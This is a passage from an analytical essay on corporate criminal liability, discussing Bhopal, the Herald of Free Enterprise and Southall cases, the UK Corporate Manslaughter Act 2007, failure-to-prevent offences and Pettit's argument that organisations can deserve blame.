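Recklessness is a more plausible charge than intent. It does not require a belief that harm is likely, so the 1996 ruling that there was no evidence of knowledge does not rule it out. The 2010 convictions don't settle whether anyone was reckless, because the offence covers both rash and negligent acts.

Some of the evidence points towards recklessness. The managers had the manuals and the 1982 inspection report, and the trial court found that several of them knew the scrubber was not working. The information was less scattered than at the kettle company, where it was split between a technician and a clerk.

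Other evidence suggests negligence. Macleod thinks that local managers underestimated the danger of the stored chemicals after the MIC production unit had closed. HSE, the British safety regulator, notes in its case study *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* that the flare had been out of use for about three months and that its critical importance had gone unrecognised. Managers who did not understand the risk could not have consciously disregarded it, even if they should have understood it.

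If a manager wrote a memo that listed the systems out of use, acknowledged the risk to people nearby and said the tank would stay full to save money, that memo would be strong evidence of recklessness. Under the American rule, a court could attribute the manager's state of mind to the company. It would also help to know what happened after the 1982 inspection. If someone at the plant falsely told the Americans that the plant had made repairs, that person probably understood that the faults mattered. If the Americans knew that the plant had not made the repairs and let production continue, that would be evidence against the parent company too.

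Records from Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia could be just as important. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes "striking contrasts" between that plant and the one in Bhopal, but Union Carbide never allowed Indian investigators to visit the American plant. If the company's engineers had compared the two and concluded that Bhopal's arrangements were too dangerous to use in America, accepting the same danger in India would look like a conscious choice.

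Evidence of how the company treated warnings could support a case against the organisation as a whole. Macleod says the company dismissed union leaders who had raised safety concerns. If letters showed that it dismissed them for doing so, a court applying Australia's corporate culture provisions might find that the company had encouraged people to ignore safety rules. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about SAIC would also be relevant, since a company that discourages warnings may be reckless about what it fails to learn.

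Knowledge would be harder to prove. A study predicting thousands of deaths from a tank leak would show that someone understood how bad a leak could be, but not that they thought one was likely. Prosecutors would also need evidence that someone expected a leak if nothing at the plant changed, such as an engineer's warning that the tank could no longer keep water out and that the scrubber and flare would not stop the gas.

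## Holding a company responsible when nobody intended the harm

India's absolute liability rule lets victims of an accident like Bhopal claim compensation without proving what anyone knew or wanted. Legislators have also left corporate intent out of criminal offences, using three main kinds of rule.

| Rule | What the prosecutor proves | How the company can defend itself | Must an individual be guilty? |
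|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The forbidden thing happened | Sometimes by showing that it took all reasonable care | No |
| Organisational fault | The company ran its activities very badly, and this caused the harm | By showing that its standards were not that low | No |
| Failure to prevent | Someone working for the company committed a crime to benefit it | By proving that it had reasonable procedures to stop such crimes | Yes |

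Green, in *The story of corporate manslaughter*, points out that criminal liability works well for companies when prosecutors don't have to show intent, as in much everyday regulation of safety and trade. In one case discussed in the Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), a worker died when a steel platform collapsed while British Steel was having it moved. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required the company to protect people it didn't employ from risks, as far as was reasonably practicable. British Steel argued that the workmen had disobeyed instructions and that its directing mind had taken reasonable care. The judges upheld its conviction because that defence would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme". The criminal lawyer Sir John Smith explained that the company had itself failed to do what the statute required, so nobody had to decide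 whose mind counted as the company's.

But a conviction of this kind doesn't show whether a company missed one precaution or ignored safety for years. After a series of disasters in the 1980s, campaigners wanted courts to be able to convict companies of a more serious offence.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured in and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, lists 193 deaths, though the official inquiry had confirmed only 188 when it reported that September.

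The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The inquiry also blamed the company, which it said was infected from top to bottom with a "disease of sloppiness". Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers on shore had refused.

Prosecutors charged the owner, P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being could commit that crime. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, disagreed, but held that a company could commit it only through someone who was its controlling mind.

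The trial collapsed in October 1990 after 27 days. Turner found too little evidence against the company and five of the individuals, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the charges alleged an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open. Turner said the risk was "not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them". The captain's lawyer said his client had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

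Prosecutors met the same obstacle after a crash at Southall on 19 September 1997, when a high-speed train to London failed to stop at a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Both devices that could have prevented the crash were switched off, one of them deliberately, and the driver was alone in the cab. The train company pleaded guilty to breaking the same safety law as British Steel, and the trial judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". But he ruled that the company could not be guilty of manslaughter unless a person whom the court could identify with the company was also guilty.

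The Court of Appeal agreed. It also refused to combine several managers' minor failures into one gross failure, and left any change in the law to Parliament. The Law Commission had drafted a bill almost four years earlier.

### The 2007 Act

Parliament passed the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* seven years later, and it took effect in April 2008. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

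1. The organisation owed the dead person a duty of care.
2. It committed a gross breach of that duty, meaning that its conduct fell "far below" what anyone could reasonably expect of it.
3. The way its senior managers ran or organised its activities was a substantial element in the breach.
4. The breach caused the death.

Under the 2007 Act, jurors consider how senior managers collectively organised the work. The Act's explanatory notes confirm that liability no longer depends on "the guilt of one or more individuals". Jurors may also consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged people to tolerate safety failures, which brings the Act close to Australia's provisions on corporate culture. Section 250 of the 2026 Act defines senior managers much as the 2007 Act does, but requires one of them to have committed an offence.

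If the ferry had sunk after 2008, jurors could have asked whether a competent operator would send ships to sea without any reliable check on the doors. The case would no longer have depended on whether the risk had been obvious to the managers. The 60,000 safe crossings would still have helped the defence by making it harder to show that the company fell far below a reasonable standard.

The 2007 Act could also apply to the kettle company if a kettle failed at the mountain hotel and started a fire that killed a guest. No manager knew both halves of the problem, so a charge under section 250 that required such knowledge would fail. Under the Act, jurors could ask whether senior managers should have arranged for sales staff to consult engineers about unusual orders. If no other manufacturer did this, the managers' failure to do so probably wouldn't be gross. The case would be much stronger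 if a death resulted from the complaints system, because any reasonable manufacturer would want its engineers to see reports of fires.

### The record of convictions

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, of which 29 succeeded. The busiest year was 2015, with eight convictions from eight cases, and there were no prosecutions in 2018 or 2019. Holder (2024), in *Deadly Oversight*, obtained later figures of 43 cases and 32 convictions. Holder, who had campaigned for the law, recalls that campaigners expected around 45 prosecutions a year. The safety charity RoSPA reports that trade union researchers found no recorded prosecutions in Scotland since 2008.

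The Act is still in use. Over the past year or so, according to Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a children's nursery and the governing body UK Athletics have pleaded guilty. Civil Society's *Charity charged with corporate manslaughter over boat deaths* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a charity and a care home in October 2026 after two people drowned on a boat trip. In December they charged two companies over the collapse of part of Didcot power station, which killed four demolition workers more than ten years earlier. Yakutina's *Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges* reports that the first hearing is due in February 2027.

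Holder complains that the few cases are against "business minnows". If so, the Act has only partly solved the problem that Gobert saw in the identification doctrine. In a small firm, the people in charge often work close to the danger, so prosecutors can more easily show that they helped to cause it. But the test may not be the main reason there are so few cases. Investigating these deaths is slow and complicated, especially when several organisations were involved. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* makes a similar point about the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, over which prosecutors are still considering charges.

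The Act has at least allowed a jury to convict a company without convicting anyone who ran it. Prosecutors alleged that Deco-Pak had let people bypass or disable safety features on a machine, and that this led to a worker's death. The jury convicted the company, acquitted one director and could not agree about the managing director, Kingsley Napley reports. Jurors who suspect a defendant must still acquit if they are not sure, so the outcome doesn't mean that both men were blameless.

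### Failing to prevent an employee's crime

Parliament has taken a different approach to financial crime. In 2010 it made failing to prevent bribery an offence for businesses, and in 2017 it did the same for failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion. The newest of these offences, failure to prevent fraud, has applied to large organisations since September 2025.

A large organisation commits this offence if an employee, agent or other person acting for it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, even if nobody in charge knew. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

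Suppose the kettle company is large enough for the offence to apply, and a junior sales manager wins an order by telling a hotel chain that the switch has passed a safety test it failed. The manager has committed fraud, so the company is guilty unless it can prove the defence. A court would want to know whether the company had noticed that staff on commission have a motive to exaggerate. It might also ask whether engineers had to approve safety claims, whether the company trained its sales staff and checked what they told customers, and what it did when it caught someone lying. A policy that nobody read would be weak evidence, but a good system might be enough even if one determined liar got round it. Section 250 has no such defence, so the company could not rely on its system in this way if a senior manager had told the lie.

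The defence also avoids a problem that Diamantis criticises in American law, where companies have an incentive not to investigate. Under the defence, a company that never looks for fraud will struggle to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

This kind of offence does not require corporate intent, but it still requires a guilty person. If the sales manager honestly misread the test report, there was no fraud for the company to prevent. The offence also does not cover a harmful by-product, such as the switches that the thin carton loosened.

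### Pettit's argument from leftover blame

These rules make companies liable but don't show that companies deserve blame. Pettit argues that they sometimes do, and that if we blamed only individuals, some of the responsibility for serious harm would be assigned to no one.

According to Pettit, someone is fit to be held responsible when they face a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is better, and can act on that judgment. He thinks an organised company can meet all three conditions. Its members can put a moral question on the agenda, reach an answer by the company's procedure, and see that the company acts on it.

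Each member of a company may have a good excuse, such as not knowing what colleagues knew or having no power to change the result alone. If only individuals can be blamed, and all of them have excuses, nobody is held responsible for the harm. Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, quotes Pettit, who calls this shortfall a "deficit in the accounting books". Pettit also warns that people could exploit it by organising a business so that everyone in it always has an excuse. His examples include the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster.

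The discursive dilemma seems to provide especially clear cases, because a voting procedure can commit a group to a harmful act that every member opposed. Suppose the three directors of the kettle company, Ann, Ben and Carol, have committed it to shipping the faulty batch by voting separately on each point. The fault turns out to be rare and cheap to repair but dangerous, and a customer's house burns down.

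| Director | Opinion of the fault | Excuse after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Rare and cheap to repair, but dangerous | She warned of the danger and lost the vote |
| Ben | Harmless and cheap to repair, but common | He trusted a test report, and opposed shipping anyway |
| Carol | Harmless and rare, but expensive to repair | She trusted the same report, and opposed shipping anyway |

If all three excuses are good, no director is to blame. Yet the company shipped a dangerous product after one of its directors correctly said it was dangerous. On Pettit's view, the company could have judged and acted better, so it can be to blame even if no director is.

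### Bad luck or several small faults

Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, finds such arguments inconclusive because they pay too little attention to how people judge an individual's responsibility. In particular, they neglect cases in which someone assesses the reasons for a decision badly. Ben and Carol were right that the company should not ship, but they were wrong about the danger, and their votes on the danger let the batch through. If Ben merely skimmed the test report, he is at fault for that, even though he opposed the shipment for another reason. Hindriks also proposes a way to distribute the company's responsibility among its members.

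Suppose instead that Ben and Carol had read the report carefully, but the laboratory had made an error nobody could have spotted. Szigeti argues that there is no deficit in such cases either, because harm comes from people's culpable wrongdoing or from misfortune. If the directors and the laboratory all did their best, the fire was a misfortune.

Pettit's defenders can point to a third possible source, the procedure. It included no step for asking the directors whether, all things considered, the company should ship the batch, and asking them would have stopped it. Perhaps the company's founders chose the procedure for good reasons and each later director reasonably assumed that it worked. In that case, the procedure was defective, but no director did anything seriously wrong by leaving it alone.

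This reply isn't very convincing for a company with three directors. Ann had just lost a vote about whether the product was dangerous, and she could have asked for a final vote on shipping it. The reply is stronger for a ferry operator, where dozens of people each follow a procedure that someone else wrote, and where the captains did complain. A critic can still describe the disaster as the sum of many small faults, but must then accept that perhaps nobody deserves more than mild blame for nearly 200 deaths.

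Some critics, such as Bhargava and Velasquez, would probably accept that. They are right that the shortfall proves nothing by itself, since an earthquake can kill thousands and leave nobody to blame. For a company to be different, it must have been able to recognise the danger and act on it. Pettit's argument therefore depends on the claim that companies are fit to be blamed. The shortfall is a reason to care about that claim, but it isn't evidence for it.

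### Whether blaming the company shields its managers

Another objection is that blaming the company lets the real culprits escape. A board may readily plead guilty on the company's behalf if that means prosecutors won't pursue the directors. Holder regrets that the 2007 Act applies only to organisations, and reports that Lord McKenzie, formerly the minister responsible, came to regret it too. Holder also describes the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. BP agreed to pay $373 million for this and other failings, and nobody at the top of the company faced charges.

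Prosecutors can pursue both the company and individuals. In 2016 two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed at a firm called Greenfeeds. The court fined the company £2 million for corporate manslaughter and gave the owner who ran the site a 13-year prison sentence. Her husband, a director, received 20 months. Pettit also thinks corporate blame adds to individual blame, so the people who designed a bad procedure or carried out its results may still be responsible for their part.

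Blaming only individuals can also protect senior managers. Thomas notes that they have an interest in finding a junior culprit. After the ferry disaster, the assistant bosun would have been the easiest person to blame. If courts can examine how a company organised its work, a trial is more likely to consider what his superiors did.

### Who pays the fine

A company can't go to prison, and when a court fines it, the money comes from people, many of whom did nothing wrong. Shareholders may lose part of their investment, staff may lose their jobs and customers may pay more. In 1909 the New York Central railway objected that punishing it would punish innocent shareholders. The problem is worse for some other organisations that the 2007 Act covers. If a court fines a police force, the public pays, and a fine on a charity can reduce the help it gives.

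For shareholders, part of the answer is that they chose to invest, shared in any profits from cutting corners and can normally lose no more than they put in. A fine no more implies that they did wrong than a fall in sales would. This answer is weaker for a warehouse worker who loses their job, since they may have received none of the profits and had no say over safety.

Deterrence offers another justification. Owners who expect to pay for deaths have a reason to appoint managers who prevent them. But the threat works only if the expected cost of a penalty is greater than the savings from neglecting safety:

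expected penalty = chance of conviction × size of the fine

Holder puts deaths at work at nearly three a week, or about 150 a year, and corporate manslaughter cases at around three a year. Even if every case succeeded, there would be one conviction for every 50 deaths. Kingsley Napley puts expected fines at £300,000 to £7.5 million, with more possible for very large organisations. A £7.5 million fine would average £150,000 per death, which a large company could easily save by cutting maintenance. This calculation understates the threat to companies, because many of those deaths involved no gross breach, and companies also face ordinary safety fines, compensation claims and bad publicity. Even so, it suggests that more frequent prosecutions might deter companies better than larger fines.

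A company can also change things that no employee can change alone. Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of people while keeping its sales targets. Penalising the bank gives it a reason to change the targets. Under the 2007 Act, a court can go further and order an organisation to correct the failure that led to a death, including defects in its safety policies and systems. It can also make the organisation publicise its conviction. Neither order takes money directly from shareholders or staff, though complying may be expensive.

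These practical arguments don't depend on Pettit's. A regulator could require a ferry company to fit warning lights without thinking that the company deserved blame, and civil damages can also deter. Some critics conclude that corporate blame is unnecessary even if companies are fit to bear it. Pettit replies that blame can itself improve a company. People who hear that their company did wrong, not merely that it owes money, have more reason to build procedures that take moral questions seriously. This is plausible for a company whose staff care about its reputation, but Pettit offers it more as a hope than a finding.

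### What intent still adds

Although courts can punish companies without proof of intent, prosecutors still have reason to look for it, partly because some serious offences require a guilty state of mind. If a junior employee deceives a customer, the kettle company may be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, but if a senior manager does it, section 250 makes the company guilty of fraud itself. The Bank of New England's failure to report withdrawals became a felony partly because the jury found it wilful.

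A company's state of mind can also affect the penalty, even when the offence does not require proof of it. In 2004 appeal judges reduced another P&O ferry company's fines over an employee's death from £300,000 to £225,000. According to the trade magazine Building, the mitigating factors put forward included that the breaches were "careless not deliberate or reckless" and that the company had not been trying to save money. Greenfeeds was in a much worse position, because the judge found that it had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. A company that meant to expose its workers to danger, rather than ignoring warnings about it, would presumably deserve an even heavier sentence.

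The public also learns different things about a company from different convictions. In the Southall case, the Attorney General's lawyer argued that a manslaughter conviction would condemn the train company more strongly than a conviction under safety law. The two charges concerned the same deaths, and neither alleged that anyone had meant to cause them. Proof of intent would give the public a further reason for distrust. Customers may be satisfied that the kettle company has fixed a careless failure to notice reports of fires once it starts checking its post for them. If a court finds that the company meant to hide those reports, customers also have reason to doubt its assurance that the new kettles are safe.
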